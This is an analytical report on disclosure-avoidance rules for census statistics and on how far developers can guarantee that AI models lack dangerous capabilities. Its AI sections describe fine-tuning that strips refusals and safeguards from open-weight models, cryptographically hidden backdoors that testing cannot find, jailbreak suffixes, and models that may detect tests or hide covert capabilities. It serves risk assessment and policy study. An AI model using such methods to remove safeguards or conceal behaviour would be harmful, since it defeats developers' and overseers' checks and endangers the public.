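By then the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, had banned the method. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June and also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It prohibits "noise infusion", defined as changing a dataset by adding random values to some entries. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, combining groups or giving ranges. They may withhold figures, known as suppression, only as a last resort.

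The ban on noise infusion covers more than differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, also counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. The Bureau swapped records in every census from 1990 to 2010, so critics of the 2020 system cannot have it replaced with that method.

The Census Project, a coalition of more than 800 organisations that rely on census data, reports in *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) that some random methods remain legal. The Bureau's leaders said they could still publish results from a random subset of records, or randomly round numbers up or down. Brookings' *What's the noise?* adds that some research products are exempt, including a synthetic version of an income survey.

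Random rounding gives less protection than it might seem to. Suppose an agency rounds counts to a multiple of 10, with the probabilities chosen so that the result is right on average. It always publishes a true count of 10 as 10, but publishes 11 as 20 one time in ten. An attacker who already knows that ten people are in the count and sees 20 can be sure there is an eleventh. This rounding doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any epsilon, because the definition requires that any result possible with someone's record also be possible without it.

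### The case for the ban and the case against it

The order's stated aim is to give the public accurate and objective information. The Census Bureau says that added noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and it calls the change positive. A sensible argument for the change is that readers can see when a number is missing or rounded, whereas a noisy number looks exact. A village council that wants to know how many children live there may find an accurate range more useful than a precise figure that is wrong.

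Dwork and six co-authors accept that coarsening and suppression worked well for most national statistics. They object to these methods for small areas and narrow industries, where so few people or firms contribute to each figure that an agency may have to remove most of the useful detail. Their brewery example also shows that combining several coarsened totals can reveal exact numbers.

They go too far in claiming that coarsening can't protect confidentiality at all. In that example, if the agency withheld the total for publicly owned firms, an outsider would generally have too little information to work out each firm's staff number. But the owner of any of the four firms could still use their own number to calculate the other three. Coarsening can work against an attacker whose knowledge the agency has guessed correctly, but it guarantees no general limit on what someone with other information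 could learn.

The order doesn't override the law that forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that identifies a person or firm, so the Bureau has to publish less or accept more risk. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing a tool doesn't remove the underlying trade-offs. The Bureau concedes that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that this could affect the figures used for redistricting.

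Opponents also object to how the department made the decision. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) describes the order as apparently unprecedented because it overrode the agencies' technical experts and took effect without public comment. According to Brookings, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the department had enough technical evidence. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) points out that even some critics of the 2020 methods are worried about the order.

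Dwork and her co-authors believe the real motive is political. They quote a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, that it would be "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals so long as differential privacy is used". The complaint was about citizenship status, and it suggests that at least some supporters saw the privacy protection itself as the problem. It doesn't prove that the department shared this aim, and the order mentions only accuracy, confidentiality and similar goals.

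A complete ban is hard to justify on accuracy alone. The Bureau could have reduced the noise by raising epsilon, as it did in 2021, or published exact figures wherever the risk was low. A ban makes more sense if the department believes the public won't trust any deliberately altered number.

### Effects on new releases

The Census Bureau set out different plans for different products in August 2026.

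| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Publish trial data for public comment in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Change methods gradually and finish by 2029 |
| Most economic indicators | Continue as before, since they already rely on suppression |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns, which counts firms and jobs by area | Look for alternatives to noise |
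| Employment statistics based on state records | Keep the noise required by agreements with states until the agreements change |

The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, a yearly survey of people and households. In August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 results because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. In a September letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Census Project (2026) urged the department to help resolve the problem and warned that businesses and local governments needed the data.

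The Bureau published the one-year estimates on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of tables with those from the previous four years. CTData chose tables containing small numbers, where losses were most likely, and found no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or missing data.

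So the order has not yet produced the large loss of detail its opponents feared, at least in those tables. But the one-year estimates mostly cover places with at least 65,000 residents, which are relatively easy to protect. The Bureau may also still be using some older protections, since the order allows it to work from internal files that already contain noise as long as it adds no more. The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they include much smaller areas. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027.

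The order doesn't apply to statistics the Bureau has already published. The 2020 tables keep their noise, and the mathematical limit on what they reveal is the same as before June. The Bureau could still expose people by publishing new exact figures from the 2020 records, but that wouldn't make the old tables more revealing. The 2010 tables haven't changed either, so the reconstruction attack still works on them.

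## Which worst-case guarantees exist for AI models

The limit on what the 2020 census tables reveal will still hold when someone invents a better attack. An equivalent guarantee for a claim that a model lacks a capability would limit what anyone could ever get the model to do. Nobody has such a guarantee, and if people can retrain the model, none is possible without a limit on the attacker's resources. Shah and colleagues write that some approaches to AI safety could offer more general theoretical guarantees, but that it is unclear whether these will be ready in time.

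### Why an unconditional limit fails

A developer can't truthfully claim that no one will ever get a model to do something dangerous, even if the model is untrained and its weights are random numbers. Such a model can't write a sentence, but the training that turned similar random numbers into today's best models would work on it too. A trained model is usually an easier starting point, because it can already use language and has learned a good deal of science. An attacker who has a dangerous model of the same design can copy its weights over the harmless ones.

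A tiny model has too few weights to hold a complicated skill, and nobody can train a skill into a model without examples or some way to tell good answers from bad. These limits rule out very little for large modern models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protections can only make harmful fine-tuning more burdensome.

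Even without retraining, it is almost never literally true that a language model can't produce a given output, because it gives some probability, however small, to almost every sequence of tokens. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce in practice on a limited budget.

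### Extracting a skill and creating one

For Li and Liu, elicitation makes behaviour that is already accessible more reliable, while capability creation brings new behaviour within reach. Reinforcement learning can do either. In a common form of it, which penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, the ideal new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(R/β)

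where R is the reward for the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a useful answer starts out a million times less likely than a useless one, it becomes equally likely once its reward is higher by β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. A rare skill can therefore become common quite suddenly. But if the model never produces the useful answer during training, there is nothing to reward, and the attacker has to bring in something new, such as worked examples, a search procedure or tools.

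To tell the two cases apart, Li and Liu suggest checking whether the original model produces the behaviour when given many more attempts. The answer depends on how many attempts are allowed. A working exploit that turns up once in a million attempts is accessible to someone who can run and check a million, but not to someone limited to a thousand. They offer this as a way of thinking about the problem and report no experiments.

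Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. The cost of a correct answer is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a model that guesses among four options has a cost of 2 bits per question. Their measure adds up the extra cost over the training examples:

excess = Σ (cost of each answer before training on it − finished model's average cost on new questions)

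Suppose two models both guess at random on a set of four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and training brings both down to 0.1 bits. The first model already had the skill. Its loss falls to 0.5 bits after one example and 0.1 after two, so its total loss above the final level is 1.9 + 0.4 = 2.3 bits. The second model has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, which gives a total excess of about 950 bits. A test before training would have given both models the same score, even though an amateur with two good examples could bring out the first model's skill and only someone able to collect a thousand could train the second.

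Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and deliberately simple examples. The measure can't provide a safe minimum, because its result depends on the training method. If one method needs 1,000 training examples to teach a skill, a better one might need 50.

### A limit with a budget and a baseline

A defensible inability claim therefore has to state what resources the attacker is assumed to have. Researchers who try to protect open-weight models already set such limits. The defence in *Gradient Immunity* (2026) is meant to stop attackers with a single GPU and about 100 harmful examples, since someone with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model instead. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch or to train one to copy another model (distillation).

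An attacker who could build an equally dangerous model anyway gains little from downloading this one. That is the idea behind marginal uplift. Let M be the model, W everything else the attacker could use, and B the attacker's budget. Then

uplift = best result with W and M on budget B − best result with W alone on budget B

Differential privacy makes a similar comparison, since it guarantees only that a result would be nearly the same without one person's record. A developer can't promise that nobody will do harm with a model, but might be able to promise that anyone who did would have got nearly as far without it. This parallel is an inference, not a claim by these researchers, and it is imperfect. Epsilon, which limits how much one record can affect the result, comes from a proof about random noise. Developers have to estimate uplift, the help a model gives beyond other tools, by experiment,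 and it changes over time. It usually shrinks as other tools improve, but it could grow if someone found a training method that worked unusually well on one model.

Small amounts of uplift can also add up, as privacy losses do. Suppose the danger threshold on a test is 50 points, the best open-weight model scores 30, and developers may release any model that beats the best available one by no more than 5. If each new model is 3 points better than the last, every release is allowed, and the seventh scores 51. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn OpenAI and other developers about this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and recommend that they consider absolute risk as well. Measuring every model against a fixed baseline would limit total uplift, as a privacy budget limits total privacy loss.

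### Guarantees about single records and small changes

Developers can train a model with differential privacy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that limits how much each training example can affect each update to the weights and then adds random noise. Google used this approach for VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025. Its guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, under a slightly relaxed definition of differential privacy. The guarantee covers every attacker, including one who has the weights and fine-tunes them, because nothing anyone does to the finished model can weaken it.

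Differential privacy limits only what VaultGemma reveals about one sequence. For ten sequences on the same subject, epsilon is 20, and the odds can change by a factor of 485 million. Google explained that VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in a single sequence but can generally supply one that appears in many. A model learns virology from thousands of documents, so removing any one of them hardly matters, and differential privacy is designed to preserve that kind of general knowledge. The noise also makes the model less useful. Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

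Certified unlearning provides a related guarantee for records removed after training. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, required that, after a record is removed, the model be almost indistinguishable from one trained without it, again within a factor of e^ε. They proved this for linear models and similar simple cases. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, extended such guarantees to neural networks by adding noise during further training on the remaining data.

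Certified removal of training documents guarantees only that a model is as safe as one trained without them. A model that never saw one virology textbook may have learned the same things from others. Even if a developer could certify the removal of every dangerous document, an attacker could still train the knowledge back in.

Randomized smoothing protects against changes to a model's input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise to a picture many times, ran an image classifier on each noisy copy and took the most common label. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A under this noise and every other label at most p_B, no change to the picture smaller than

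(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Here σ is the size of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the colour values. Since the system has to estimate the probabilities from samples, there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each by only 0.0017, less than half the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The guarantee holds for any change within the limit, whatever present or future method is used to find it, but doesn't cover larger changes.

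*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar guarantee for text. Some jailbreaks add a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request. The paper's method deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit, and runs a safety filter on every version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the shortened prompts is the original request. The attacker therefore can't hide a request this way if the filter would have caught it without the nonsense. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out. The guarantee supports a narrow claim about a safeguard and isn't evidence that the model lacks a capability.

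### Proofs about whole models, and about what testing can't find

If a model is small enough, researchers can prove facts about its behavior on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy for each of several small networks, similar to language models, that were trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Shorter proofs, which relied on understanding how the network worked, usually guaranteed a lower minimum accuracy.

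There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so a real language model can't be tested on all of them. Even faster proofs would need a formal definition of the dangerous capability, and nobody has written one for helping someone build a weapon, as they have for finding the largest number. A proof about one set of weights also no longer applies after an attacker fine-tunes them.

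*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing can't find some planted behaviours. The construction uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The person who plants the backdoor builds a model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The model gives whatever answer that person chose if the signature is valid, and behaves normally otherwise.

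To trigger the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no practical amount of computing can do if the signature scheme is secure. This makes the backdoor harder to find than the triggers Srivastava studied, which a few million random queries would probably hit. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from people who can see all the weights. They proved this for a simple type of network, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

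The result matters most to someone evaluating a model from a supplier they don't trust. It gives much less reason to doubt an honest developer's claim about misuse, because ordinary attackers don't have the key.

### Filtering the training data

No proof limits what an attacker can do with a model trained on filtered data, but filtering has done better than most protections in experiments where attackers can change the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two listed keywords, 8% to 9% of the total. Another version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword filter would have removed from the later part of the training data. Filtering used less than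 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with protections added after training. That is still a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around $100 at $3 per GPU-hour.

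O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running the attack for longer would add little to its cost. They expect the main obstacle to be good training data, since their dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create. But that obstacle gets smaller if someone publishes a suitable dataset or a newer model can write one.

Filtered models can also still use information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers put a paper's abstract there, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that online search tools create the same gap. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the document could read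 it without the model, so the model adds limited uplift. This argument is good for isolated facts but weaker when the user needs help combining many technical papers.

Later work has found both better and worse results. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger ones. However, the 1/7,000 figure describes the original training, not how hard it would be for an attacker to undo the filtering. Undoing it took 13 times as much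 fine-tuning data as undoing a leading unlearning method.

Rosati and colleagues retested one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. At one training speed, its score on hazardous-biology questions rose from 41% to over 60% in about 126 steps. At a slower speed, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. These results show that a step count means little without the training speed. They don't directly contradict the 10,000-step figure, because the two teams used different settings and measured success differently.

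How well filtering works also depends on what the developer removes. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied a genome model whose developers had left out a broad group of viruses. Fine-tuning on some of the missing viruses quickly restored the model's ability to model their close relatives, but helped much less with distant ones. A developer therefore can't rely on removing a few named organisms. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems most durable when it covers a whole scientific field. They think it is still unclear whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computers.

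Rosati and colleagues devised a method that provably makes harmful fine-tuning very slow, as long as nobody tries to get around it. But they also proved that, for a broad class of such methods, an attacker who understands the defence can restore the normal speed by enlarging the model. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. A lasting guarantee would have to come from another kind of defence.

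### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Without a proof, a developer can still attack its own model as strongly as its resources allow before release. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it was about to publish. For this test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train an equally capable model from scratch.

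OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises. They compared the trained model with three open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

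| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
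| Tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking exercises | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not tested |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also judged that releasing the weights was unlikely to advance open-weight biology capabilities significantly, and it published them.

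This is much stronger evidence than testing the model as released, because the released model refused so often that it scored zero on the long biology answers. OpenAI's training methods were probably better than those of nearly any outsider at the time. The comparison with other open-weight models was also cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models. Fine-tuning them would probably have raised their scores and made the uplift from gpt-oss look smaller.

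The team tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, and none added more than four percentage points. Extrapolating from repeated attempts, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one working on a live system would risk detection.

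Wallace and colleagues list several things a later attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their agent software was simple, and they think more specialist hacking software, or a setup that hands tasks to helper agents, could raise the scores. They also didn't restore the biology material that OpenAI had removed or reduced in the original training data, though they doubt that doing so would bring quick gains. A later attacker could also use training methods that didn't exist in 2025, and could have a newer model write the practice problems that o3 wrote for OpenAI.

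The result therefore supports a claim about a well-funded attacker in August 2025. It sets no upper bound on what an attacker with the same budget could get from gpt-oss-120b today, and OpenAI can't recall the weights. The comparison with rival models is also out of date, but a mistake would now do less harm because an attacker can start from a more capable open-weight model.

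## How developers and regulators date their claims now

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. The framework largely determines whether the developer later revisits a result like OpenAI's for gpt-oss-120b. Twelve companies have published one since a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

Two laws now refer to these frameworks, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to submit a framework that meets set criteria to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording in a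 framework makes one harder to establish.

### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI sets rules for itself in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its duties under California law and the EU Code.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's own rules, April 2025 | OpenAI's legal commitments, May 2026 |
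|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of elicitation | No set standard | As much as the stated adversary could extract, with the best available scaffolds | "State-of-the-art" evaluations |
| Safety margin | No figure | No figure, but testers allow for better elicitation later | "Appropriate" margins, no figure |
| Regular interval | A report every 3 to 6 months | None set | A decision every 6 months on whether to update the report |
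| Events that force new work | A significantly more capable model | A new frontier model, a big change in how people can use an old one, or an unexpected jump in capability | Good reason to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| If the model is too dangerous | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk; delay if clearly ahead of competitors | Add safeguards before release, or halt development at the highest level | No release without more protection |

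OpenAI's rules come closest to a usable standard for elicitation, because they tie the testers' effort to a particular adversary. Under these rules, testers should use the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses. Testers should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

OpenAI also accepts, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, that any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. But a lower bound can't show that the model's capability is below a threshold, which OpenAI has to conclude to clear it. The safety margin has to cover any capability that elicitation missed, and neither company says how large that margin should be.

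Anthropic's earlier policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin expressed as a sixfold increase in training scale. According to its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), the company found in a 2024 review that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and changed the policy to reflect this.

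Both companies now create a margin by acting early. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold that required one. This is sensible when nobody can measure the elicitation gap, but it depends on the company recognising that it is unsure. Meta's team had no such doubt about its hacking tests in 2024.

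Both companies also use fixed baselines for some kinds of uplift, which keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI compares a novice's ability to make a known biological or chemical weapon with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's suggested baseline for new kinds of weapon is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

However, the baseline can change when the companies decide what to do about a dangerous model. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do this, OpenAI must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, but its board and the trust that oversees the company must then approve the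 report.

### New models prompt more tests than new methods

Anthropic promises an extra analysis between its regular reports if it releases a significantly more capable model. It also promises one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. It doesn't list a new elicitation method as a reason for an extra analysis.

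Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every model publicly available on a chosen date, which must be within 30 days of publication. Older models therefore get some attention at least every six months. But Anthropic doesn't promise to repeat older models' tests with newer methods, so it could meet this commitment with old results. Each report must also review certain past decisions, including changes to safeguards and missed safety goals, but the required review doesn't include checking whether an earlier claim that a model lacked a dangerous capability was wrong.

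OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". It decides when that is, and could improve its tests for the next model without retesting the last one. OpenAI can also rely on a negative finding about one model when it releases another, so the evidence for a new product can be older than the product. If it has judged a model to be below the High threshold, versions that it fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no extra safeguards, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

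The EU rules could put more pressure on developers to retest. OpenAI says they require it to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents. A published method that made a harmless-looking model dangerous should also meet that test.

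OpenAI must also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. It's unclear whether capabilities "change" when only elicitation improves. A developer that looked only for changes to the model would have no reason to update its report after a retest like the one Google ran on GPT-4 Turbo.

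A six-month schedule can leave a mistake uncorrected for a while, but more frequent testing can be rushed. Anthropic originally had to test every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff wanted more time to improve their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The review that reported the delay also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers, though Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

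A longer interval is a reasonable trade-off if the testers use the time well. Adding an immediate retest whenever someone publishes a much better method would make a slow schedule safer. Neither company clearly promises to do this, and neither issues findings that expire unless renewed, as some privacy experts' certificates do.

### What happened when a result changed

The clearest recent case is OpenAI's Astra model. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, making it the first that OpenAI had rated Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how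 to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's 2025 rules require it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said it expected to update those rules before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting was under way in August, when Astra was already close to the threshold. New monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. OpenAI planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards, so the case for its safety came to depend on whether the safeguards would hold rather than on what the model couldn't do.

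Astra shows the benefit of continuing to test before release. If OpenAI had stopped at the preliminary evidence, it could have chosen the more convenient interpretation. The revised rating also has an advantage over a negative one, because better elicitation can't make it wrong.

Anthropic's promises have become less strict. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a very capable model, no competitor is close and it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

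That argument is plausible, but it makes the consequences of a failed claim harder to predict. Anthropic remains free to do more than its policy requires. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A competitor or regulator reading the policy in July couldn't have known this would happen.

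### How companies word their conclusions

Most readers see a company's conclusion rather than the tests behind it. The table shows how much of the information needed for a dated claim appears in the wording of three conclusions from 2026.

| Conclusion | Date | Method | Budget | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold" for automating AI research (Anthropic) | 10 February | Partly subjective assessments | Not stated | Not stated |
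| "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" (Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)) | August | Not stated | Not stated | The models themselves |
| Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" (OpenAI) | 1 September | Additional evaluations, with suitable tools and access | Not stated | Not stated |

All three claims have dates, mainly because the companies dated the documents containing them. None includes a budget or an estimate of how long the conclusion should hold. A budget matters least for Astra, because a success needs less explanation than a failure.

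Anthropic was unusually frank about the weakness of its Opus 4.6 statement. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This fits the AI Security Institute's advice to trust inability arguments less as a model approaches the threshold.

The *Risk Report* has about nine pages on its claim about covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without people noticing. The limitations Anthropic lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that they could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. These are good reasons to reopen the claim, and Anthropic could make them more useful by naming a result that would lead it to reopen the claim.

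Anthropic gave more precise dates for a test of its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks that get past its biological-weapons filters. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and has had hundreds of participants. Anthropic compared the two using bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September, and announced in October that it had met the goal.

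Readers can see from that wording which safeguard Anthropic tested, when, and against whom. The wording also gives some evidence for a premise Clymer's argument depends on, that the developer's red team is at least as good as the attackers it stands in for. The attackers here were a few hundred volunteer bounty hunters. Anthropic hopes the system will help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, but beating these volunteers doesn't show that it can.

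The AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, gives the most complete test conditions. Both models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The institute had hardened the network and hadn't deliberately planted a way in. It had also turned off the models' safeguards, used no human defenders and, through a setup mistake, given the models extra initial access. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

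These details let readers decide how far to extend the result. It is strong evidence that someone with little money could use an unprotected version of GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a similar, unmonitored network. It is much weaker evidence about attacks on a company whose security staff would notice them, or attacks by a user who first has to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The institute disclosed the setup mistake, although leaving it out would have made the result look more impressive.

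The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, but that finding holds only for the institute's conditions.

### Audits of the frameworks and the evidence

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices from all twelve documents would have scored 54%.

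The graders' criteria included building safety margins into thresholds and continuing to check whether protections still work. They point out that better scaffolding or a new kind of attack can require stronger protections even if the model stays the same. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%, and the combined best practice reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks relied on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", so outsiders couldn't tell what the company would do after a bad result.

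Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised, so the low totals don't mean that the companies did only a fifth of what they should. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, also helped write the standard they used. The comparison between companies is more persuasive than the absolute scores, because it shows that at least one developer had already made each of the stronger commitments. The grades are out of date for Anthropic, which rewrote its policy two months later, and they don't cover OpenAI's newer framework.

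A 2025 critique, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, found weak elicitation in companies' reports on particular models. It also found that the companies rarely explained how their results supported their conclusions. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did so well on one that the test could barely measure further progress, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, without explaining why or saying what score would have changed that conclusion.

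That omission mattered later because OpenAI used o3 as one of its reference points when it judged that gpt-oss-120b was safe to release. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, then scoring below o3 was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

Google DeepMind gave even less context for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It said the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. As evidence, it mentioned open-ended red-teaming and published results from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. The word "yet" suggests the finding may not last, but DeepMind didn't say what would change it. The model's hacking scores were low enough to make DeepMind's conclusion plausible, though DeepMind didn't publish the thresholds for those either.

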